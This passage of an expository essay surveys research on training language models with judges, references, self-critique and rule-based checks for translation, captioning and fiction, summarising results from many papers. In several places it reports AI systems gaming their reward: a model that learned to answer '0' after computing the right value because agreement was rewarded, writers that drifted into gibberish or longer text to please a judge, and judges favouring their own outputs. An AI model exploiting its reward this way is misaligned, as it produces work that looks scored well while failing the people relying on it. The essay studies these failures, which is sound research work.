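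Suppose that, for a given source text, human translators produce translation y with probability p_human(y) and the generator produces it with probability p_model(y). The discriminator sees equal numbers of both and outputs D(y), its estimate of the probability that a human wrote y. It learns to maximise

p_human(y) · log D(y) + p_model(y) · log(1 − D(y))

The derivative with respect to D(y) is p_human(y)/D(y) − p_model(y)/(1 − D(y)). Setting it to zero gives the optimal discriminator:

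D*(y) = p_human(y) / (p_human(y) + p_model(y))

Putting D* back into the objective and adding up over all translations gives

V = 2 · JSD(p_human, p_model) − log 4

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. It is never negative and is zero only when they are identical. The generator is trained to minimize V, which is smallest when it produces every translation exactly as often as humans do. D* is then one half everywhere, so the discriminator provides no further training signal.

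If one human in a million would write a particular brilliant translation, and the generator has learned to produce it once in a thousand attempts, the optimal discriminator gives it a probability of about 0.001 of being human. Training then makes that translation rarer, for the same reason it would make a strange error rarer. Real discriminators are imperfect, so a generator may settle on a distribution other than the human one, but the objective does not favour a better distribution over a worse one.

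A developer can raise the limit by choosing better people to write the references. The two translation scholars who wrote their own versions after rejecting three agency translations would set a higher standard than the agencies. But a generator that matches the distribution of a group's work also reproduces the weaker work, so its quality is the group's average rather than its best.

### Averaging the errors of many references

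Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove this last point and then show a way around it. They consider k experts, each of whom produces outputs with some average reward R(f_i). A generator that imitates all of them perfectly has the distribution f̄, an equal mixture of theirs, and its reward is

R(f̄) = (1/k) · Σ R(f_i) ≤ max R(f_i)

An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so perfect imitation never beats the best expert. Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the outputs are, can get around this limit. A low temperature moves probability towards the outputs that were already most likely. If each expert plays the best chess move 40 per cent of the time and their mistakes differ, the best move is the most common one in the mixture, so a generator that always picks the most common move will always play the best one. This amounts to a majority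 vote among the experts.

The researchers tested the idea by training small language models on written records of games from the chess site Lichess. They used only games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500, and gave the models neither the rules nor the players' ratings. With the temperature close to zero, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. Most of the gain came from a few positions where the lower temperature avoided a serious mistake.

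The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does the same. The stronger players' moves were less varied, although the researchers could measure this only in common positions. Averaging therefore stopped helping as the players improved, and superhuman training would need it to help with strong players.

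The chess models' ratings measured their play but had no role in training, so premise 1, that training reaches only what the scorer can tell apart, doesn't apply. The same approach could work for translation, because translators also make individual mistakes, such as misreading a date or missing an idiom. A generator that learned from thousands of translators could avoid most of these mistakes, which would make it more reliable than any one of them. But if most translators misunderstand the same idiom, a majority vote keeps the mistake, as it does with raters who share a bias.

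Voting also works less well when there are many good answers. Suppose 60 per cent of translators choose an idiomatic version of a sentence, split evenly between five wordings, while 25 per cent choose the same stiff literal one. The literal version is the most common, at 25 per cent against 12 per cent for each idiomatic wording. The problem grows with length, since no two people write the same story. Zhang and colleagues found that a lower temperature improved answers to reading-comprehension questions, but those questions had short, correct answers.

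Zhang and colleagues also prove that if each expert is good at a different kind of input and guesses randomly elsewhere, a low-temperature generator can do well on every kind. A system that learned from legal and medical translators could beat each of them on a mixed set of documents without beating either in their own field. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization as three ways a model can surpass the sources of its data. The chess models are an example of denoising. In the paper's experiments with simulated experts, diversity in the training data helped models surpass their sources.

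Only generalization would clearly produce a translation of a single text that is better than any human's. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

### Training against references

Captioning researchers used references as rewards well before current language models. In *Self-Critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2017), Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues trained a captioner to raise its CIDEr score, which measures how similar a caption is to several human captions of the same image. For each image, the captioner produced a random sample and its most likely caption. The reward was the sample's CIDEr score minus the most likely caption's score, so training favoured samples that scored higher. This raised the best CIDEr score on the standard COCO benchmark from 104.9 to 114.7.

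Human captions scored only about 85 on that benchmark, so the system's captions were closer to the human references than another person's caption typically was. This can happen because the system could aim for what most people would mention, while a person loses points for mentioning something unusual. So when there are several references to match, a system can score far above humans without writing better captions.

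*BLEUBERI*, by Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), applies an even simpler score to general requests made to a language model. It uses BLEU, which is

BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ is the share of the output's words that also appear in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. B penalizes outputs shorter than the reference and is otherwise 1. The generator samples a group of outputs for each request, and reinforcement learning compares each output's BLEU score with the group's average.

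Suppose, for example, that the reference is "Paul stood his sister up again" and the generator produces three outputs.

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul stood his sister up yet again | 6/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 0.64 | +0.21 |
| Paul never stood his sister up again | 6/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 0.64 | +0.21 |
| Paul left his sister waiting again | 4/6 | 1/5 | 0/4 | 0/3 | 0 | −0.43 |

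The second output reverses the meaning but gets the same reward as the first, while the third, a reasonable translation, gets the lowest. Practical versions of BLEU replace the zeros with small numbers, which raises the third score but doesn't change the order.

The results of *BLEUBERI* are surprising given how badly BLEU does here. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU agreed with human preferences on general requests about as well as strong reward models did. Generators trained on BLEU were competitive with those trained on reward models across four benchmarks, and human evaluators rated the two about equally. Long answers probably help, because two good answers of several hundred words share many names, facts and phrases, and one misplaced "never" matters less to the total. The references came from capable language models, so the results mainly show that a weaker model can learn from a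 stronger one's answers through a very crude comparison.

Two later methods use the reference less literally. In *NOVER* (2025), Liu, Qi and colleagues have the generator reason before it answers, and reward it for reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable. This needs no separate judge, and the trained models beat models of the same size trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek R1. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (ICLR 2026) describes RLVRR, which extracts key terms and stylistic properties from a reference and rewards outputs that have them. It outperformed direct imitation of references, even though the imitation training used ten times as much data.

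RLVRR gives the generator more freedom than BLEU does, since many different texts can contain the same key terms. But someone or something still has to decide what is essential in the reference, and an excellent answer that takes another approach may lack those terms. Both papers show that references can train a generator efficiently. But both papers compare their results only with those of other training methods, so we can't tell whether a generator became better than the people or models that wrote its references.

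### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A reference is most valuable when it contradicts what the judge believes, because otherwise the judge would have reached the same verdict without it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges follow the reference then. They took factual questions from four datasets and replaced each correct reference with a false one, such as another person's name. They asked 13 judges to grade answers strictly by the reference provided, so an answer that matched the false reference should have counted as correct and the true answer as incorrect.

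On one science dataset, GPT-4o gave the right verdict 98.5 per cent of the time with the original references and 49.8 per cent with false references drawn at random, about what guessing would give. Most of the errors came from rejecting answers that matched the reference. The problem almost disappeared when the false reference matched the judge's own answer, so the judges could follow the task but relied on their own knowledge instead of the reference. Detailed instructions, worked examples and asking the judge to reason first did not solve the problem.

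Newer judges did much better. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 percentage points. A version of Qwen-3-30B trained to reason lost 13.8 points on the science questions, while the version without that training lost 49.3. Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't remove the weakness. That is true of model size within the families they tested, but these results suggest that other improvements can nearly remove it.

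A judge is sometimes right to override a reference. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges spot an incorrect reference and grade the response correctly despite it. The references in Lee and colleagues' experiment were also false, and judges usually deviated from them more when they were random, and often absurd, than when they were plausible. The experiment therefore measures obedience, and an obedient judge passes on every error in its references. A judge for superhuman training would need to know when the reference is more reliable than its own knowledge, which it can't work out from the reference alone.

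### When the reference leaves out a good answer

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) examines references that are correct but incomplete. Two language models answered questions from three factual datasets, and human annotators checked a sample of the answers. Of the 115 answers they judged correct, 48 did not exactly match any reference, often because they were worded differently. None of the 26 wrong answers matched. A looser test, which accepted any answer that contained a reference, rejected 19 of the correct answers and accepted two of the wrong ones.

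LLM judges can recognise a paraphrase of a reference answer, but not a correct answer that the references omit. Feng and colleagues examined 26 answers that a dataset had marked wrong but the study's annotators found correct. Judges that saw only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average. Judges that also saw facts retrieved from Wikipedia scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

So a match with a reference is good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. In a check of 624 answers, a judge that relied on references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66. The researchers built a grader that accepts answers that match a reference and checks the rest against retrieved evidence. On new answers, its average error was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight conventional graders.

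These errors don't cancel out, because almost all of them mark correct answers wrong. The researchers used exact-match labels to choose between ways of estimating a model's confidence. The chosen method looked better than the model's own stated confidence by those labels but was worse by human ones. If a system gave an answer only when it was at least 80 per cent confident, then of every 100 answers, the chosen method would withhold 57 more correct ones than the stated confidence would, but only 8 more wrong ones. On a second set of questions, the effect was smaller and might have been due to chance.

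Factual questions have few correct answers, and the references still missed many of them. A reference makes a verdict reliable only when the answer matches it, which good translations and stories almost never do. The retrieved facts also have no obvious equivalent for judging style, but a judge can check accuracy against the source text or the image.

### A reference beside the source

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, an October 2026 preprint by researchers at a company called Hosho, compares the two kinds of evidence directly. Before running their experiments, the researchers wrote down 83 testable predictions, many of them derived from cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the thresholds they had set. Most of the quantitative predictions from the theory failed, so the measurements are more useful than the theory. The records of the predictions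 are in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet check the dates.

In the main comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked summaries of news articles for factual errors. It saw the summary alone, or with a human-written reference summary, the original article, or both. The researchers repeated the test on factual questions with one right answer, with background facts in place of the article. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of errors the judge flagged and the share of correct material it did not flag. Guessing would score 0.5.

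| Shown to the judge | News summaries | Questions with one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

The reference was the best evidence for questions, but for summaries it was useless alone and harmful beside the article. With only the article, the judge wrongly flagged 31 per cent of correct sentences, and adding the reference raised this to 70 per cent. This is probably because two good summaries select different facts, and the judge treated a true sentence as an error if the reference didn't contain it. The judge could have checked the article, but comparing two short summaries is easier than searching a long text.

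The finding comes from one collection of summaries and one judge, although the researchers found it again when they repeated the runs. They used a small language model to check whether each error the judge reported matched a marked one, and no person reviewed those matching decisions. The question-answering result also follows partly from the setup, because a correct answer repeats the reference and is easy to approve.

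The same problem seems likely for captions. If the reference mentions two dogs and a caption also mentions a lighthouse, the judge should check the image instead of penalizing the lighthouse. In translation, though, showing the judge the source lowered the share of errors it found by 7 to 11 points for two language pairs translated out of English. The researchers suspect that the source made the judge focus on meaning in a language it reads less well.

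### Acting on a judge's report

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* also tests what happens when a system revises its work in response to a judge. Programs scored the revisions, so a judge's mistakes could not count as improvements. The three tasks were IFEval, a set of requests with checkable requirements such as a word limit; a set of factual questions; and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems. The table shows the percentage of requirements met or answers correct after one round of revision.

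| Feedback | IFEval | Factual questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84 | 77 | 88 |
| Judge without the relevant material | 70 | 73 | 85 |
| An instruction to revise, with no report | 87 | 74 | 69 |
| Judge with the relevant material | 88 | 78 | 86 |
| Exact report from the checking program | 90 | 81 | 91 |

On IFEval, the uninformed judge's reports led the system to fix 90 unmet requirements and break 331 that it had already met. With no report, it fixed 98 and broke 56. Over successive rounds in a smaller sample, the share of requirements met fell from 85 per cent to 73, then 71, then 68.

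This was a severe test, because the uninformed judge on IFEval saw neither the request nor its requirements. The researchers therefore ran a milder version in which the judge saw the request without the requirements. Its reports still lowered the result by 8 percentage points, while an instruction to revise with no report raised it by 6 on the same responses. On the factual questions, the uninformed judge's reports lowered the result about as much as the instruction alone did.

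Once the judge had the material, it mattered which model was judging. Gemini helped little or not at all on factual questions and arithmetic, but Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the results by about 16 points on factual questions and about 6 on arithmetic. The researchers think the accuracy of the complaints matters more than their number, since each false complaint can lead the system to change something that was right. The program's reports were accurate because it compared each response with fixed requirements or an answer key. No program can do that for the style of a translation or the ending of a story, so a system that revises them has to rely on a judge whose complaints may be wrong.

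## Can a model improve by criticising its own work?

In the revision experiments, a judge's report changed one response at a time. A developer can also train a language model on its own judgments of its work. The model writes several versions of a translation or story, a copy of the model compares or grades them, and the copy's verdicts serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. This requires no human ratings and no stronger model.

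Self-criticism looks like the plainest case of circularity, since the scorer has no information that the generator lacks. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) start from this objection in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. A result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, implies that a model can't create new information by training on its own outputs. But it may contain knowledge that rarely shows up in what it writes. They suggest that self-training brings this knowledge out, which they call sharpening. A sharpened model produces approximately y*(x), the highest-scoring output of a reference-free scorer, with the model itself as the scorer. Sharpening makes a model do reliably what it could already do sometimes, but it can't teach the model an idiom that wasn't in its training data.

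The simplest self-reward is the probability that a model assigns to its own output. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks, sampling up to 50 answers to each question and keeping the most probable one. This often beat the usual method of choosing the most likely next word at each step. On a set of mathematics problems, one model's correct answers had noticeably higher probabilities than its wrong ones, so the probabilities were useful for choosing between answers.

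### How a mediocre judge can train a reliable writer

Suppose a model writes a good version of a sentence one time in ten. When it compares a good version with an ordinary one, it picks the good one 70 per cent of the time. It writes two versions and keeps the one it prefers. Both are good 1 per cent of the time, and exactly one is good 18 per cent of the time. The kept version is therefore good in 1 + 0.7 × 18 = 13.6 per cent of cases.

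A developer can train the model until it writes good versions at this new rate, then repeat the process. If p is the share of good versions before a round of training, the share afterwards is

p′ = p² + 0.7 · 2p(1 − p) = 1.4p − 0.4p²

The last column of the table is for a judge that is also right 70 per cent of the time on average, but has a blind spot. It is right 80 per cent of the time on four fifths of the texts and 30 per cent of the time on the rest.

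| Rounds of training | Good versions, judge equally accurate on all texts | Good versions, judge with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 24% | 28% |
| 6 | 50% | 61% |
| 11 | 90% | 80% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 80% |

In the first case, the judge's accuracy never rises above 70 per cent, but the writer becomes almost perfectly reliable because the judge's small advantage over chance accumulates from round to round. In the second case, the model learns to write well on most texts but almost never does on the others, because each round removes some of the good versions it used to produce. The judge with the blind spot also gives faster progress at first, so a developer who watched only the early rounds would prefer it.

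If the model never writes a good version, training can't make good versions more common, however accurate the judge is. If it writes one in a million, training can still make them more common, but the developer may need a million samples before there is anything to reward. Huang and colleagues prove that filtering a model's outputs and training on the best ones works if the model gives enough probability to the outputs it would score highest, a condition they call coverage. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual outputs can work without this condition, but exploration only helps the model find outputs it would rate highly and doesn't make those ratings correct.

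### Stories judged by the model that wrote them

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, ran such a loop on short fiction with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model wrote eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compared them in pairs on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence or natural dialogue. Each story's reward was the share of its comparisons it won. Training began with one criterion and added another every 100 steps until there were 13, and the newest always had half the weight.

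They also worked out what drives the improvement. The expected gain from letting a judge choose between two outputs is

gap = μ · ν

where μ is the average difference in quality between two outputs for the same prompt, and ν is the judge's accuracy minus one half, with more weight on pairs that differ more. In the example above, 18 per cent of pairs contain one good and one ordinary version, so μ is 0.18. The judge's advantage over chance, ν, is 0.2. Their product is 0.036, which is the rise from 10 to 13.6 per cent. A small step of idealised reinforcement learning improves average quality in proportion to this gap. Progress stops if the outputs become equally good or the judge can't tell them apart, and training does damage if the judge prefers the worse ones.

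A second calculation shows why each criterion is judged separately. If 13 criteria count equally and two stories are closely matched, one overall verdict gives only 1/169 as much information about, say, the dialogue as a verdict on the dialogue alone. But separate verdicts require more comparisons. Eight stories make 28 pairs, so judging every pair on all 13 criteria takes 364 comparisons per prompt.

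Training can also over-optimise a criterion. When Motwani and colleagues trained models on one criterion for 200 steps, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. The method therefore moves on to a new criterion every 100 steps.

The reward can't show whether the stories are improving, because the average story always wins half of its comparisons, so the evidence has to come from judges who played no part in training. Three annotators with experience of creative writing each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written which, and they preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5 per cent of the time. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the figure was similar, at 73.9 per cent on the FictionBench benchmark. The trained model kept improving past 1,000 steps, while a model trained with absolute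 scores on a fixed checklist levelled off within a few hundred and reached 57.5 per cent.

It is less clear that adding criteria gradually was responsible for the improvement. Pairwise comparison with the whole checklist from the start already reached 69.6 per cent on FictionBench. Three runs that added the criteria in random orders scored between 73.9 and 81.0 per cent on FictionBench, but between 51.4 and 72.1 per cent on another writing benchmark. With so much variation, a four-point advantage may not be meaningful.

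People contributed to this "self-improvement" by writing the 13 criteria, which include familiar advice from writing courses such as "show, don't tell". They had to know what to look for in a story, though they didn't have to be able to write better stories than the model. Motwani and colleagues also report a 14.6 per cent improvement on HealthBench, a test of health advice, but they drew the training criteria partly from the test's own marking criteria, so this result is weaker evidence than the blind comparison of stories.

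### Did the model learn anything new?

A preference for the trained model doesn't show that it gained an ability. Suppose a perfect judge picks the best of N outputs from one model and compares it with a fresh output from the same model. Each of the N + 1 outputs is equally likely to be the best, so the chosen one wins with probability

N / (N + 1)

A model that always wrote as well as the best of its own three attempts would beat its former self 75 per cent of the time, which is more than 70.5 per cent.

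The annotators' mistakes probably hide part of the difference. Any two of them agreed on roughly 80 per cent of pairs, as we would expect if each were independently right about 89 per cent of the time. In that case the trained model's stories were really better in about 76 per cent of pairs, which is similar to the result of picking the best of three or four attempts. Sharpening alone could explain an improvement of this size.

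The improvement is more striking in comparisons with a larger model. GPT-5.2 judged the original 4-billion-parameter model's stories better than those of the 14-billion-parameter version 1.8 per cent of the time, rising to 27.9 per cent after the smaller model was trained. If the first figure is accurate, the smaller model could already write a winning story about once in 55 attempts, and training made such stories 15 times as common. But 1.8 per cent is only about five of 280 judgements, and GPT-5.2 could have been wrong in all five. In that case, some of the trained model's winning stories might be of a kind that the original model practically never wrote.

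A direct test would draw hundreds of stories per prompt from the original model, have people pick the best, and check whether the trained model's stories beat those too. Whatever the result, the trained model still lost most comparisons with larger models in the same family, so its fiction is far from superhuman.

The method worked better with larger models. The trained model's win rate over the untrained one rose from 54.6 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2 per cent at 14 billion. This is encouraging for the loop because it suggests that stronger models have more unused knowledge to draw on, but each model was compared only with its own earlier version.

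### Training the judge along with the writer

A frozen judge can't improve alongside the writer. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained one model, Qwen3-8B, as both writer and judge. The model wrote four responses to each prompt and compared every pair four times, with the order swapped in half of the comparisons. It earned a reward as a writer when its responses won comparisons. Its verdicts earned a reward when they agreed with the ranking from all the verdicts combined, and a penalty when they disagreed.

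After a few dozen training steps, the trained model's stories had a win rate of 61.5 per cent against the original model's, and its summaries 62.8 per cent. Training the judge as well seems to have helped, since a version that rewarded only the writing had a win rate of about 45 per cent against the full method on both tasks.

GPT-4o, which was separate from the training signal, judged these results, but no people checked its verdicts. GPT-4 Turbo gave similar verdicts on the summaries, which is limited reassurance because both models come from OpenAI. The trained model's stories were also 21 per cent longer than the original model's, and LLM judges often favour longer text. On stories, GPT-4o gave the untrained 8-billion-parameter model a win rate of 81 per cent over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is surprising enough to raise doubts about GPT-4o as a judge of stories.

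Agreement with its own verdicts is also a limited standard for a judge. It discourages random errors and, when the order of the texts is swapped, always choosing the second one. But a judge that always prefers the more ornate story is consistent too. Ou and colleagues could correct one such bias, a preference for longer texts, because they already knew about it. They ignored comparisons between texts of very different lengths and gave a larger reward to shorter winners. The average summary stayed at around 600 tokens during training with these rules, but grew past 1,000 without them.

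*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a separate critic to train a writer. Given two texts, the critic writes out principles for judging them, then a critique, and then a score for each. The "Zero" means that the writer learned without human-written examples. The critic first learned from critiques by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then from about 10,000 writing comparisons in Alibaba's in-house preference data. It therefore brought in information from outside the writer, so the loop was not closed.

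For each prompt, the writer wrote several texts, and one was picked at random as the standard for the rest. A text earned +1 if the critic preferred it to the standard and −1 otherwise. The standard therefore rose as the writer improved, unlike a fixed reference answer.

On a test of creative writing, the critic picked the preferred text only 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 64.7 per cent for a conventional reward model trained on more data. But the writer trained with the critic scored 3.84 on the company's own evaluation, and the one trained with the reward model scored 2.83. The reward model's writer had begun to produce gibberish, although it got the highest score of any model on WritingBench, a public benchmark. The two writers were also trained with different algorithms, so the critic may not explain the whole difference.

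The company's evaluation used another reward model, trained on human judgements of its own test prompts. People compared only a version that started from a fine-tuned model. On 166 prompts, they judged it better than its starting point 47 times, worse 13 times and equally good 106 times. Against the same model trained with the conventional reward, they judged it better 28 times, worse 18 times and equally good 120 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The human comparisons therefore show improvement over the starting model, but no clear advantage for written critiques over the conventional reward.

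### When a model learns to agree with itself

Self-reward is easier to study on problems with short answers, because researchers can check whether the model was right. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a loop in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer counts as correct. Reinforcement learning then rewards every attempt that gave that answer. According to the paper, this should work as long as, at each stage of training, the majority answer is better on average than a single attempt.

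That condition can fail on individual questions. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward pushes a model towards always giving the answer it was already most likely to give. If a model answers a question correctly 40 per cent of the time and gives the same wrong answer 45 per cent of the time, training will eventually make it wrong every time.

Rewarding a model when its attempts agree can also lead it to an answer that is merely easy to agree on. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a 3-billion-parameter model after 846 steps of this training on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel, and again answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward because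 all the model's attempts agreed, and training had taught the model not to use knowledge it still had.

Stories have no majority answer, but a related failure occurs when training favours a model's most probable outputs. Ou and colleagues compared their method with one that rewards a model for its own confidence, which had worked in mathematics. On summaries, their method won by 86 per cent to 14. They suggest that favouring the most probable outputs conflicts with the variety that open-ended tasks need. The model that Motwani and colleagues trained on a fixed checklist deteriorated in another way, repeating phrases more often than the original model and sometimes inserting stray symbols into its stories.

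Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over equally good ones from elsewhere. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists the reinforcement of a model's own preferences among the known risks of self-generated rewards. If every candidate came from the same model, a fixed bonus for that model's work would cancel out. A bonus for familiar wording would still affect the ranking, because some outputs are more typical of the model than others. At the extreme, the judge would choose the version that the model was most likely to write.

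On the mathematics problems that Huang and colleagues tested, the answer to which the model gave the highest probability was often right. In translation, a very similar rule ranked "powerful cat" above the correct "hangover" for the German sentence. A judge that relies on familiarity can't tell whether unusual wording is a mistake or the best thing in a text. If that judge is frozen, it would keep pulling the writer back towards the original model's style.

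### Can the critic keep pace?

The best evidence that a critic can improve without human labels comes from translation. Lyu, Song and Qu (2026), in *Is Human Annotation Necessary?*, trained a model to mark errors in translations and rate their severity. For each translation, Qwen3-30B produced 256 different sets of error marks. The researchers treated the set most similar to the others as correct, trained the model on these sets, and repeated the process. They then tested the model on professional-style error annotations from a 2024 competition, which were not used in training.

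| Training | Ranking translation systems | Ranking individual translations | Locating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 0.518 | 0.874 |
| Human annotations | 0.826 | 0.571 | 0.915 |
| Own consensus, two rounds | 0.864 | 0.573 | 0.933 |

Training a model on the average of 256 of its own attempts matched or beat training it on human annotations on all three measures. Human annotators are inconsistent, and a model that imitates them learns some of that inconsistency. Averaging removes much of the model's own random error. This result counts against the idea that only a skilled person can improve a scorer.

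But if the model gets an idiom wrong in most of its 256 attempts, the consensus is wrong too. The critic also stopped improving in the third round. Lyu and colleagues suspect that the attempts had become too alike to provide further information. After two rounds of the version in the table, the variance in how well the attempts agreed with one another had fallen about 150-fold. The experiment improved only the critic, so it doesn't show how reliable the critic's scores would be if a translator were trained to maximise them.

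To stay ahead of an improving generator, a critic needs a source of information that doesn't run out. One option is to train it partly on tasks with known answers. A developer can take a good translation, delete a "not" or change a date, and reward the critic for finding the error. The developer doesn't need to translate better than the generator, because they know what they changed. This could help a critic keep catching errors of meaning, but it is harder to plant a subtle flaw in a story's ending and be sure that it is a flaw.

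Skill at finding planted errors might carry over to judging style. Jia and colleagues have some evidence of transfer in the opposite direction. Their critic trained only on Chinese writing, but it also picked the better response 87.4 per cent of the time on RewardBench, an English benchmark that covers reasoning and safety. They don't report the model's RewardBench score before this training, so the training may have contributed little.

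Whether self-critique helps with an error depends on why the generator made it. A system that used a feminine Czech noun for the two record-holding nurses may still have learned that the men's 100 metres is for men. If asked directly about the nurses' sex, it could identify the mistake, and training on that verdict would make the correct translation more common. But a system that interprets "posé un lapin" as a phrase about a rabbit will repeat the mistake when it critiques its translation, and training on that verdict will make the error more consistent.

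Developers can check whether a model can usefully criticise its own work by testing it as a judge on the questions it answered wrong, which are the ones it most needs to learn from. In the comparison by Krumdick and colleagues, GPT-4o's verdicts on these questions were better than guesses even without a reference answer, but Phi-4's were not.

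## Can open-ended quality be turned into questions with checkable answers?

Anyone who knows a little Czech can check whether a translation uses a feminine noun for two men, though nobody can look up whether the translation is good. If developers could split enough of what makes a translation, caption or story good into questions this narrow, a scorer could answer them without expert skill, and premise 3 would be much weaker. Someone would still have to choose the questions and find a source for the answers. Researchers have taken answers from a person who wrote them down, from the image or text itself, from the way they set up an experiment, and from outside sources such as Wikipedia.

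### Rules written for a single sentence

The Last Translation Benchmark, which Zouhar and colleagues released in September 2026, contains 3,456 inputs in 109 languages. Most are short texts, but some are images, recordings or videos. A contributor writes an input and a correct translation. A website then shows the contributor up to ten machine translations to check for mistakes. The contributor also writes verification rules, short conditions that any acceptable translation must meet. Each input has 1.8 rules on average.

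A language model checks each translation against each rule separately and may answer only "pass" or "fail". The website accepts a submission only if the contributor's own translation passes every rule and at most two of the machine translations do. Another contributor, fluent in the relevant languages, then checks that the input is fair to a human translator and that the errors matter.

Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated the two nurses who share a men's world record as "sestry", a feminine noun. The rule specifies that the nurses are men and that "sestra" is wrong, so the judge only has to look for that word or a similar one. A judge asked for a score out of 100 would have to work this out without the rule and also decide how much the error matters.

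Zouhar and colleagues compared this method with generic judging on 911 of the hardest text inputs. Six language models applied the rules and, separately, scored each translation from 0 to 100 without seeing the rules. The table gives the range across the six models.

| Translator | Passed every rule | Generic score |
|---|---|---|
| Human contributors | 90–100% | 62–91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37–44% | 72–95 |
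| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28–36% | 76–90 |
| Google Translate | 1–4% | 48–67 |

Without the rules, all six judges scored Gemini's translations above the contributors' own. The low pass rates show that a generic judge can rate a translation as good despite an error that a fluent speaker thought serious enough to report. They don't mean that these systems usually translate badly, because contributors looked for inputs that would make the systems fail.

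Twenty-two annotators rated the contributors' and six systems' translations of 317 inputs, and their ranking of the seven differed from the rule-based ranking in only one pair. On a scale where 1 means identical order, agreement with the annotators was 0.91 for the rule-based rankings, 0.35 for generic judges and 0.16 for automatic metrics. The rules also reduced self-preference. Gemma 4 ranked its own translations higher than other models ranked them, by 28 per cent of the scale without rules and 9 per cent with them.

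A judge can rank systems correctly even if some of its verdicts are wrong, and the paper doesn't report how often single verdicts were right. The contributors' translations had already passed every rule with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, but two smaller models, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, failed 10 and 9 per cent of them. A developer who used one of these smaller judges in training might therefore penalise about one good translation in ten.

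### What the rule writer contributes

Fluent speakers also changed their judgments after reading the rules. Before reading them, the annotators gave the contributors' translations an average of 81 and Gemini's 77. Afterward, they gave 91 and 68. They may have missed some errors at first, or noticed them and thought them minor. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that annotators and contributors sometimes disagreed about what was important. If so, a rule adds the contributor's priorities as well as knowledge.

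Models that saw the contributors' rules before translating had an average pass rate of 90 per cent, compared with 13 per cent with rules they had written themselves and 7 per cent without rules. Some of the contributors' rules practically give the answer away, for instance by stating that "babka" means a pastry in the sentence being translated. But generic judges that didn't see the rules also raised their average score, from 69 to 86. The score from the reference-free version of MetricX fell slightly, from 82 to 80, so training on that metric would not have rewarded these corrections.

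Rules therefore move the need for skill to the people who write them, but writing rules takes less skill than the target task. A contributor has to find one fault in a translation, even if the rest is better than anything the contributor could write. A Greek speaker with good English can explain that "Cry me a river" sounds mocking without being able to translate a novel. The benchmark also asks for a correct translation, but only to prove that one exists. Rule writers could thus keep correcting a system that had overtaken them overall, as long as they could still find faults in its work.

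Rules seem less able to guide a system beyond the faults that somebody has found. Two translations that pass get the same score, even if one is stiff and the other elegant. Once all of a generator's attempts pass, the scores no longer vary, so reinforcement learning has no differences to learn from. A generator can also satisfy a rule without serving its purpose. The nurses rule only excludes "sestra" and similar words, so a translation about two new doctors would pass. The contributor could add a rule against that, but only after thinking of it.

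Other rules leave the hard part to the judge. A Thai joke in the benchmark plays on the word for elephant, and its rule requires the translation to keep the joke by playing with spelling and sound, as the contributor did with "elefat". The judge still needs a sense of humour to decide whether another pun is as funny.

Rules might still help with errors they don't list if a generator learned a general habit from them, such as looking for evidence of sex before choosing a gendered noun. That would contradict premise 1, that training reaches only what the scorer can tell apart. The benchmark's results don't show whether this happens, because Zouhar and colleagues used the rules only for evaluation, and they ask others not to train on them except in controlled research.

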